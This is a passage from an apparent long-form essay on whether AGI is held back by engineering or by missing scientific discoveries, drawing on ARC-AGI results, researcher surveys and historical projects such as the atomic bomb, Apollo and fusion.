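Deutsch's argument is harder to answer in this way, because he names what is missing. If machines could not produce new explanations, training larger ones might never help. Mathematics offers a partial check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter at 30 per cent. A solution found by a machine would count against Deutsch, because finding a proof takes many guesses and much criticism. He could still reply that people posed these problems, and that choosing a problem is part of what he means by creativity.

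### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A program can become excellent at Go by playing millions of games, but that is little evidence of how it would cope with a new game. In the formal definition that the non-profit ARC Prize uses, intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system picks up new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how different the new tasks are. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up ARC Prize to run tests based on this idea.

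Each puzzle in the early ARC-AGI tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) introduced a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Ordinary language models scored zero, and models trained to reason at length scored in single digits. The organisation said that the puzzles exposed missing abilities that do not "spontaneously emerge" from scaling up. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a public competition in 2025 and that the best reached 24 per cent. It describes the year's main advance as the "refinement loop", in which a system works on one puzzle at a time, proposing a solution and repeatedly improving it.

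By March 2026 models had little room left to improve on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize replaced its puzzles with the 135 small games of ARC-AGI-3. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions that takes. About 500 members of the public played the games to provide a human standard. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports first scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

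The gap closed within months. In July 2026 three researchers entered a system called Tycho on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. It scored 100 per cent on the public games, which they could study beforehand. Tycho had a model write a working simulation of each game and test it for errors. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7 per cent on games outside the public set under the standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under conditions that let it keep more of its earlier work, it scored 99.9 per cent, using fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize writes in the same account that it had expected machines to need more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

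Supporters of the engineering view see this as a repeat of what happened with the MATH benchmark. Some sceptics accept part of their argument. Kriuk (2026) argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that scale alone cannot lead to general intelligence, but grants that larger models acquired abilities, such as writing passable code, that people had thought impossible without a new design. Chollet's side was right that pre-training alone did not solve the puzzles, but wrong if it meant that the ability would stay out of reach for long. The scores by themselves do not show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new methods such as the refinement loop.

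There are also reasons to doubt that the result settles the question. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The action count leaves out the enormous amount of text the model learned from before the game began, and under Chollet's definition such experience counts against a system. People have mistaken one hard test for the whole of intelligence before. According to Coefficient Giving, some AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess.

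Chollet proposes combining neural networks with program synthesis, an automatic search for short programs that explain the examples. He and Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this. In 2025 Chollet said he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. ARC Prize has begun a fourth version of the test and plans a fifth. Its reasoning, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), is that the field can declare AGI when the organisation can no longer find gaps between people and machines. Each version is therefore a partial test of the sceptical position.

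Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the weakness is more fundamental than any one test shows. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI had returned to an "age of research" after several years when companies could rely on making models larger. He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* presents this remark alongside more confident ones from Altman and Amodei.

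Sutskever's example was a teenager learning to drive, who notices and corrects mistakes without a teacher scoring every attempt. He attributed this to a value function, a sense of how well things are going before the outcome is known. Reinforcement learning already uses value functions, so the term alone does not identify what is missing. When Patel asked how to build a machine that learns as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but could not discuss them freely. He nevertheless expected such a machine in five to twenty years, or between about 2030 and 2045. The forecast rests on an undisclosed idea, so nobody outside his company can check it. But it shows that someone can think AGI needs new research and still expect it soon.

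### Learning after training

When a company finishes training a language model, it fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. The model can still use text in its context window, but doing so does not change the weights, so the model loses what it learned from the text once the text is gone. A new employee, by contrast, is usually much better at the job after six months. Researchers call this ability to keep learning from experience continual learning, and language models lack it. Companies cannot solve the problem by leaving training switched on, because adjusting the weights to fit new material tends to damage older skills, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

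Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is the best-known advocate of continual learning. His views are awkward for believers in scale, who often quote his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that computation has driven progress in AI more reliably than knowledge that researchers built in by hand. But in September 2025 Sutton told Patel that language models were the wrong place to start. He argued that they learn to imitate what people have written, whereas animals and people learn from the consequences of their actions. He wants agents that have goals and keep learning from experience for as long as they run, with no separate training period.

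This is more consistent with the essay than it may seem, because human writing is also knowledge that people supply. That supply is limited, as Aschenbrenner recognised when he called for a way for models to learn without it. Reinforcement learning on set tasks provides some of what Sutton wants, but it stops when the company releases the model.

Other researchers share the concern. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that current systems could not learn continuously, planned poorly over long periods and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have. The low memory scores in *A Definition of AGI* are consistent with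 these findings.

Amodei answers that a model can learn what it needs from a long enough context window. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him. Under the benchmark's standard conditions, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. With the same weights, the best score was 37 percentage points higher in the second set-up, so better record-keeping can evidently make up for much of what looks like a missing ability.

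But the games are short, and human testers got through about nine in a 90-minute session. A system that can remember everything it learned in a ten-minute game may still be unable to absorb six months of experience at work. Continual learning is an engineering problem if record-keeping can be extended that far, but a scientific one if someone must first discover how to change the weights without damaging them. ARC-AGI-3 was not designed to distinguish between these two possibilities.

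### Modelling the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that larger language models will not reach human level because text records only a small part of what people and animals know about how the world behaves. He proposes instead a world model, a network that learns mainly from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. It predicts the important features of a scene and ignores details such as the movement of every leaf. A machine with such a model could plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the best. In October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun said that getting all this to work would take years, if not a decade. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on this approach.

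The AAAI panel's report, AAAI (2025), contains a chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies, which argues that watching video is not enough either, because a passive observer does not learn how to act. An agent that can push things and see what happens can test its ideas about cause and effect. Text also leaves out much common sense, since writers assume that readers already have it. But the chapter also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for human-level robots, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles.

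The psychologist Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun that language models lack a dependable model of the world. In 2019 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that recognising statistical patterns does not enable a system to reliably combine familiar parts in new ways. Marcus's remedy, which differs from LeCun's, is to join neural networks to symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit facts and rules. In AAAI's 2025 survey, 62 per cent of those who answered the questions on reasoning believed that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at human level.

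In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, and Musk did not accept. Marcus and Davis proposed five tests for settling such a bet, including writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. A computer can check the code and proofs, but the cooking is much harder to check, and mistakes in a kitchen do more harm.

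While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a compact notation for recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. When ARC Prize also allowed it to run code, it wrote a program to solve mazes in one of the games. It then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it saw. Marcus could fairly call this the mixture of neural and symbolic methods he has been asking for, but Astra wrote the symbolic part itself. If models can do this whenever they need to, nobody has to discover a new design to get that mixture.

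A kitchen is much more complex than these games, however. The games have a few fixed rules, so a short program can describe one completely. No short program describes how dough feels when it is ready, and a model may have to learn such things in a way that cannot be written down as rules. Recent results therefore do less to weaken the scientific argument about physical understanding than the one about learning from few examples. How much physical understanding matters depends on the definition of AGI. A definition based on paid work that people do at a computer requires little of it, while one that covers "virtually any cognitive task" includes predicting what will happen if someone moves the pan.

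### What researchers said when asked

Sceptics often cite the survey that accompanied the AAAI panel's report in March 2025, in which 76 per cent of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Press accounts described the survey question more narrowly. TechSpot said it was about adding computing power and data to current models, and The Decoder's headline mentioned only language models.

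The original wording is broader, but it doesn't make clear whether "scaling up" includes the modest new techniques that laboratories produce every year. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and counted on such techniques, so he might well have answered "unlikely" if the question excluded them. The 76 per cent may therefore include people who think AGI is engineering-limited.

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research and about 20 per cent were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered those on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and embodiment, so the 76 per cent may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. AAAI warned of bias in the embodiment results because the people who answered those questions were likely to be already interested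 in the topic.

University researchers know the field well, but few of them had worked on the largest models. Like company executives, they also have a stake. Fortune (2025) reported in the same month that many researchers regarded the executives' predictions as marketing that helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. That suspicion is reasonable, but academics would have less to contribute if scale were enough, and AAAI's own report says that the movement of AI research into companies has called the role of universities into question.

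Another survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked whether existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, a question closer to the distinction between engineering and science. Twenty-seven per cent of participants agreed that they can. A paradigm is broader than a particular model or model size, so participants could agree and still expect improvements in technique. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, while academics and engineers both averaged below 2.5.

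Respondents to the AAAI survey answered before AI systems had beaten ARC-AGI-2, before ARC-AGI-3 existed and when models trained to reason at length were only a few months old. Expert opinion in this field can change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI researchers' median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a similar survey a year later, though it also notes that changing a question's wording can substantially change the answers. The 76 per cent is good evidence of what a mostly academic group thought in early 2025, but the test results since then are better evidence on whether learning from few examples was out of reach.

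## The case that AGI does not fit either class

Some people reject the choice between calling AGI science-limited and calling it engineering-limited, for unrelated reasons. Some think AGI is nearly all engineering but still needs one or two discoveries. Some point out that builders have often made machines work before anyone could explain them, so a goal may require neither a known principle nor a new one. Others suspect that AGI belongs to one class, but that nobody can tell which until someone builds it.

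### A small number of missing discoveries

Demis Hassabis is the best-known supporter of the mixed view. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Unlike LeCun, who considers large models like today's a dead end, Hassabis is sure they will be a key part of any AGI, but he is unsure whether they will be enough on their own. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs". He leaned towards thinking that scaling up existing ideas would not be enough, but was not certain.

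In a Bloomberg interview the same week, he allowed for more, speaking of one or two breakthroughs or perhaps "a small handful, less than five" (Stellar Moments, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). He gave 50–50 odds that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would be enough on their own. By April his count had come down. He told the start-up investor Y Combinator that he did not think more than one or two big ideas remained to be found, and that the chance of there being any was about 50–50 (transcribed in StationLM, *How to Build the Future*, 2026).

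Continual learning is always on Hassabis's list. He studied memory for his doctorate and takes a clue from the sleeping brain, which replays important events and works them into what it already knows. DeepMind borrowed replay in 2013 for a program that learned to play Atari games, but Hassabis said in April that nobody had worked out how to add new learning to a model that took months to train. He also wants better memory. Models now keep everything in the context window, including trivial or wrong information, and by his estimate a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video.

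Hassabis also sees gaps in long-term planning, in modelling the physical world and in what he calls consistency. A model may solve maths olympiad problems and then make an elementary mistake when someone rewords a question. He sometimes plays chess against Google's Gemini model and reads its reasoning. Occasionally it identifies a move as a blunder, finds nothing better and plays it anyway. He thinks one or two tweaks might fix faults like this.

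The last gap is scientific creativity, which matters because Hassabis defines AGI as having every cognitive ability that people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that coming up with an important conjecture is "much harder" than proving one. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

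Despite these gaps, Hassabis expects AGI soon. In January 2026 he said it was five to ten years away and put the chance of reaching it by 2030 at 50 per cent. In a conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he said 2030, give or take a year. By October he was telling the *Wall Street Journal* that it would take two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*), which means between late 2028 and late 2029.

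These dates depend little on his list of gaps. In *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview from April 2026, he recalled that when he and his co-founder Shane Legg started DeepMind in 2010, they extrapolated computing power and algorithmic progress and estimated that AGI would take about twenty years. That points to 2030, and he thought they were "pretty much on track". Like Aschenbrenner's forecast, this one assumes that researchers will keep finding useful ideas at the usual rate, and it does not take into account how many abilities are missing.

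### Whether anyone can count discoveries in advance

The number of faults in present models need not match the number of discoveries needed to fix them. Hassabis names six faults but thinks at most a few big ideas are needed. This implies that he expects one idea to fix several faults, or ordinary improvements to deal with most of them. Both are plausible. A safe way to update a model's weights, for example, might improve its memory, planning and consistency together. But fixing one fault can also expose another that nobody could see before, so the current list may be incomplete. His estimate of the number of ideas needed also fell between January and April, although he still described continual learning, memory and long-term reasoning as unsolved.

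Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of his day, made a similar count in a 1900 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, when he said that two clouds obscured the theory of heat and light. Experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and gases held less heat than the theory predicted. Kelvin had picked out the right problems, but anyone judging by their number would have greatly underestimated the work that remained. Physicists needed relativity to explain the ether experiments and quantum mechanics to explain the gases, and these two theories replaced the foundations of the subject.

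Unforeseen discoveries can also make a goal easier. Hassabis said at Stanford that probably his only scientific surprise of the previous fifteen years was how well transformers learned language from the internet without having to act in the world. So he had not expected one of the most important steps towards AGI, and it removed an obstacle. His count of what remains is useful as an expert's opinion that no large gap is in sight, but it isn't an upper limit.

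By definition, the mixed view is hardly a separate position, because a goal that needs even one discovery is science-limited. Odds of 50–50 would then only express uncertainty about which class AGI belongs to. But the mixed view differs on how far money can help. Hassabis calls computing power the main bottleneck, because laboratories need it both to train larger models and to run experiments. Researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale, or it may fail when they put it into the main system. More money therefore lets them make many more attempts to find the missing idea, though it doesn't guarantee success.

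### Machines that worked before anyone could explain them

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, did not yet exist. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat, and Rudolf Clausius and the future Lord Kelvin formulated the theory's basic laws around 1850. By then steam engines were powering factories, ships and trains.

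Meanwhile, engineers had improved the engine by trial and measurement. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small test engine, changed one thing at a time, and used the results to roughly double the efficiency of Newcomen's design. James Watt realised that the engine wasted steam because it heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke. He added a separate condenser, which stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot, and his engines burned less than half as much coal as ordinary Newcomen engines for the same work.

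These builders were not working in complete ignorance, though. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Scientists had been measuring atmospheric pressure since the 1640s, and anyone who knew the figure could calculate roughly how hard the piston would push. Nobody could calculate how efficient such an engine might become. Carnot's work eventually led to an answer. The largest share of its heat that any engine can turn into work is

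1 − T<sub>cold</sub> / T<sub>hot</sub>,

where the two temperatures, measured from absolute zero, are those at which the engine gives off heat and takes it in. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and gives off heat at 40 °C (313 kelvin) cannot exceed about 16 per cent, however well someone builds it. So the knowledge that made the engine possible came decades before it, and the theory that set its limits came more than a century after.

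AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, is a recent example from AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and biologists had spent fifty years trying to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It learned from the roughly 150,000 structures biologists had worked out by experiment, and does not simulate the folding. It also compares the sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that touch tend to change together as a protein evolves. Hassabis said at Stanford that most people had expected to wait at least ten or twenty years for enough data and the right algorithms.

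Scientists still have no general theory for calculating the steps by which a protein chain folds into its shape, and AlphaFold did not provide one. But here too, some essential knowledge came first. By the early 1960s, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen had shown that a protein's sequence can determine its shape, so DeepMind's researchers had good reason to think the data contained the answer. They also needed ideas of their own. Their first version won an international prediction contest in 2018, but they had to redesign the network to reach the much higher accuracy of the later version.

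Like the breeding of sugar beet, these cases count against the claim that AGI must wait for a theory of intelligence. They also show that a goal can be neither engineering-limited nor science-limited in the strict sense, because people can reach it by trial and measurement without knowing its governing principles beforehand or needing to discover them on the way. AGI would be such a goal if developers reached it by following scaling laws that nobody could explain.

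The steam engine and protein-structure prediction are much weaker evidence that present methods will achieve AGI. Newcomen's customers could measure how much water an engine raised, and DeepMind could check its predictions against structures that laboratories had measured. Researchers have no such agreed measure for AGI, and no database holds the right answers for a skill like choosing which scientific question to ask. It is also easy to pick only successes as examples. Alchemists had furnaces, recipes and centuries of practice, but no amount of trial and error with chemical reactions could have turned lead into gold, because such reactions do not change one element into another. The brain shows that AGI is possible, but not that present methods can achieve it.

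### Experts who misjudged how near they were

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards he thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes an atom releases more than one new neutron. But he knew of no element that would behave this way, and searched for one without success until other scientists discovered fission at the end of 1938, a little more than five years after Rutherford's speech.

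Wilbur Wright misjudged how long an engineering-limited goal would take. In the summer of 1901, the Wright brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903.

Hardly anyone was closer to these problems than Rutherford and Wright, so expertise was clearly not enough to judge how near a solution was. But people retell such stories because success came so soon afterwards, and they pay less attention to experts who were too hopeful. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme that cost about $100 million a year. Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* describes its aim as what people would now call AGI, and says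 that DARPA misjudged how ready the science was. The historical record is a reason to distrust confident claims that a goal is near as well as confident claims that it is far off.

Yudkowsky used Wright's remark in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", to argue that no agreed signal will come before AGI. He began with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 38 per cent of groups of three did. People in a group look at one another to decide whether something is an emergency. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that it is acceptable to leave.

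Yudkowsky thinks there will be evidence that AGI is near, but that people will keep arguing about what it means. In his view, researchers judge how far off an achievement is by how hard it seems with their current tools, and it may seem hard until shortly before someone does it. Events in 2026 fit his argument well. Weeks after OpenAI and Huang made their claims about GPT-6 Astra, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away. Industry leaders who can't agree on whether AGI already exists were unlikely to agree on a warning that it was coming. However, his argument is about agreement, and one person can have good evidence that others reject or overlook.

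### Signs that a large project could finish the job

Levin and Maas, who presented their paper at a 2020 workshop on evaluating progress in AI, hoped to find measures that could serve as a warning. They say that AGI research will be on the "runway" once researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and defined the remaining problems well enough for a massively funded project to solve them within several years. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, a share worth about $80 billion a year in 2020.

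Money on this scale helps only if people can divide up the work. Levin and Maas call a problem's divisibility its "surface area". In 1932 the American government could have spent 40 per cent of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists did not yet know enough to break the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium or shaping explosives, that separate teams could work on. Because surface area is a matter of degree, it describes a goal that is part engineering and part science better than a two-way classification does.

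They considered three possibilities. They thought the most likely was that a runway lay ahead but needed more basic research first. The second was that the field might already be on the runway, if scaling up models like GPT-3 was enough. The third was that there would be no runway, because one cheap idea would suddenly turn existing technology into AGI. They considered this unlikely because the bomb, the moon landing, the human genome project and the Large Hadron Collider had all required large-scale engineering. But they had chosen their precedents from among large engineering projects, so the pattern is weak evidence. If Hassabis is right that only one or two ideas may be missing, the third possibility deserves more weight, because much of the expensive equipment already exists.

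Levin and Maas proposed six signs that the runway is near. The last column gives a judgement of how far each is present in 2026.

| Sign | What it means | Present in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | Researchers have a list of problems whose solutions would add up to AGI | Partly |
| Production function | They can estimate how much progress more computing power, data or time will bring | Partly |
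| Capital intensiveness | Progress depends heavily on things money can buy, such as hardware | Yes |
| Parallelism | Teams can try several ways round each obstacle at the same time | Mostly |
| Feedback speed | Tests soon show whether an approach works | For some abilities |
| Behaviour of key actors | Laboratories seek far more money, or governments abruptly change policy | Yes, among companies |

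Researchers now agree fairly well on the main weaknesses of current AI systems, and Hassabis's list overlaps with the AAAI panel's. But these lists are not yet a roadmap, because nobody knows whether fixing every weakness would produce AGI. The production function is also incomplete, because scaling laws do not predict abilities. Hassabis says returns from scaling are smaller than at first but still substantial, which does not establish what reaching AGI would take.

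Hassabis says that all the leading laboratories are trying to solve continual learning, and that DeepMind pursues both scaling and new designs. LeCun thinks the field is exploring too few alternatives, and complained at Davos that everyone in Silicon Valley was "digging the same trench". If he is right, having many laboratories work in parallel offers less protection than it seems to, because one flaw in language models could delay nearly all of them.

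Feedback is fast for skills such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slower for the abilities on Hassabis's list. Researchers may have to wait months or years to find out whether a system can keep learning through six months of work or carry out a plan that takes years, unless they can simulate the task. Robots also have to practise in the physical world, and Hassabis told Bloomberg that artificial training data is much harder to create for physical tasks than for digital ones.

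The behaviour of companies has changed most. In 2020, according to Levin and Maas, no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and OpenAI avoided strong public claims that its methods would lead to AGI. Since then Altman and Brockman have made such claims, and Kahn wrote in January 2026 of "trillions of dollars" flowing into AI. Even one trillion over ten years would exceed $80 billion a year. Levin and Maas had expected that only a few of the richest states could afford a project of this size.

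Some of this behaviour has other explanations. Companies also buy computers to serve paying customers, and Google has to run its models for billions of users. When Kantrowitz mentioned a joke that no company close to AGI would depend on advertising, Hassabis said it was reasonable to ask why firms that claimed AGI was near would bother with advertisements. Hassabis's own change of job is also hard to interpret. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reported his view that AGI was "close at hand" and that giving up daily management would let him concentrate on its broader development. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the same reorganisation to delayed models and prominent departures.

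In 2020 Levin and Maas took the behaviour of laboratories and governments as fairly strong evidence that AGI was not yet on the runway. If scaling with modest improvements turns out to be enough, AGI was already on the runway then, and almost everyone who could have funded the work failed to notice. If AGI still needs a basic discovery, today's companies may be repeating DARPA's mistake with far more money. The companies' spending would look much the same in either case.

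## Whether knowing the principles made past goals quick: five cases

Forecasters who call AGI an engineering problem mostly expect it within a few years, as if knowing the principles made a goal quick to reach. This section compares that assumption with five earlier goals: the atomic bomb, the moon landing, fusion power, a cure for cancer, and Salvarsan, the first effective drug against syphilis. They provide some support for it and one large counterexample.

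How long a goal took depends on whether you start counting when somebody finds the principle, when somebody first tries to use it, or when a government commits serious money. For the moon landing, these dates span more than half a century.

### The atomic bomb

Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, but his main candidates for running it, beryllium and later indium, both failed. On 21 December 1938 he suggested withdrawing his patent in a letter to the British Admiralty, which was keeping it secret. He had not heard that the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had that same week found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split.

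By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission released about two or more neutrons. If two of those neutrons each split another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles with each generation. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, contains about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, and doubling reaches that number in about 81 generations. Each generation takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process would take less than a millionth of a second.

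In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that about 600 grams of pure uranium-235 would sustain such a reaction. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. They had overestimated how readily neutrons split the nucleus, but they were right that an aeroplane could carry the bomb, which was what mattered to a government.

Most of the remaining work was industrial. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Over 90 per cent of the money went on building factories and producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and less than 10 per cent on the weapons. But the builders also depended on discoveries made after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, including plutonium, which chemists at Berkeley first identified in early 1941.

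Making plutonium in quantity required large reactors, and the first, at Hanford in Washington state, started up on 26 September 1944. Within about a day its power fell and the reaction stopped. Some hours later it started again by itself. From the timing, physicists worked out that fission was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons more strongly than any other known substance and half of which decays every nine hours. As a precaution, DuPont, which built the reactor, had added about 500 fuel channels to the 1,500 the physicists asked for. Operators loaded the spare channels with uranium, which made up for the lost neutrons.

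The other surprise made a planned plutonium bomb unworkable. Designers at Los Alamos had intended it to work like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another. This design fails if a stray neutron starts the reaction before the pieces have come together. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured the first plutonium from a reactor and found far more spontaneous fission than in earlier samples made in a cyclotron, because reactors also produce plutonium-240, which splits without being struck by a neutron. A plutonium gun would have blown itself apart before most of the metal reacted, so the laboratory abandoned it in July 1944. It turned to implosion, until then a smaller project, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The first test, on 16 July 1945, released as much energy as about 25,000 tons of TNT. The gun design still suited uranium, and the designers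 trusted their calculations so much that they never tested a complete uranium bomb before the attack on Hiroshima.

An engineering-limited goal can still involve discoveries. The builders had a theory that let them quickly work out why a design had failed and what might work instead. They had also paid for alternatives and spare capacity before they knew they would need them.

The test came almost twelve years after Szilard's idea, six years and seven months after the discovery of fission, and just under three years after the US Army set up its project in August 1942. People who say the bomb was quick usually count from the discovery of fission or the start of the Army project.

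### The moon landing

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the theorist whom Drexler took as his model, published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903:

Δv = v<sub>e</sub> ln(m<sub>0</sub> / m<sub>1</sub>).

Here Δv is the speed a rocket can gain, v<sub>e</sub> is the speed of its exhaust, m<sub>0</sub> is its mass with full tanks and m<sub>1</sub> is its mass with empty tanks. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Kerosene and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second, so the full rocket must weigh about 23 times as much as the empty one. Propellant would make up about 96 per cent of the take-off mass, leaving 4 per cent for tanks, engines and cargo. Anyone could therefore see on paper why a moon rocket should drop its empty stages on the way, and why liquid hydrogen, with its faster exhaust, was worth using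 despite being hard to handle.

For the next half-century, hardly anyone with money wanted to go to the moon. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and it rose about 12 metres. Governments paid for bigger rockets because they wanted missiles. When President John F. Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May 1961 to commit to a landing before the end of the decade, the United States had fifteen minutes' experience of human spaceflight. NASA chose its method, in which a small lander separates from a ship in lunar orbit, only in July 1962. Until uncrewed probes landed safely in 1966, some scientists worried that a lander would sink into deep dust.

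One of the worst engineering problems was unstable combustion in the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. Each F-1 burned about two and a half tonnes of propellant a second. In some tests, pressure waves swept across the combustion chamber. The waves made the propellant burn unevenly, and the uneven burning strengthened the waves, which could destroy the engine in a fraction of a second. Engineers understood the separate processes, such as gas flow and droplet evaporation, but could not calculate how they would interact in a chamber of that size.

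After losing an engine this way in June 1962, NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, set up a programme to fix the problem. Engineers set off small explosive charges in running engines to start the waves deliberately, then timed how long they took to die away. They changed the size and angle of the holes that sprayed in the propellant, and tried different arrangements of baffles, which are metal dividers that break up the waves. After roughly 2,000 full-scale tests, they had a design in which the waves died away within about a tenth of a second. The F-1 first flew in November 1967, and none of the 65 engines that flew on Saturn V rockets failed. Even then, no theory could have predicted the final design.

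Here trial and error made up for a missing principle in a project whose other principles were well known. It worked because each test lasted seconds and gave a clear result, and because NASA could afford to wreck engines.

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, just over eight years after Kennedy's speech and 66 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. Newton's laws, which Spiegelman named as the knowledge that made the landing possible, had been known for 282 years.

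### Fusion power

Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. In 1934 Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Ernest Rutherford fused deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in a Cambridge laboratory. By 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the reactions that power the stars. In November 1952, eighteen years after the Cambridge experiment, American physicists exploded the first full-scale hydrogen bomb, using a fission bomb to ignite it. There is still no commercial fusion power plant, ninety-two years after the Cambridge experiment.

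Physicists have also known for a long time what a plant must achieve. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated the conditions under which a fusion fuel gives out more energy than it loses. In a later form of his criterion, the easiest fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, will keep itself hot if

n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> keV·s/m³,

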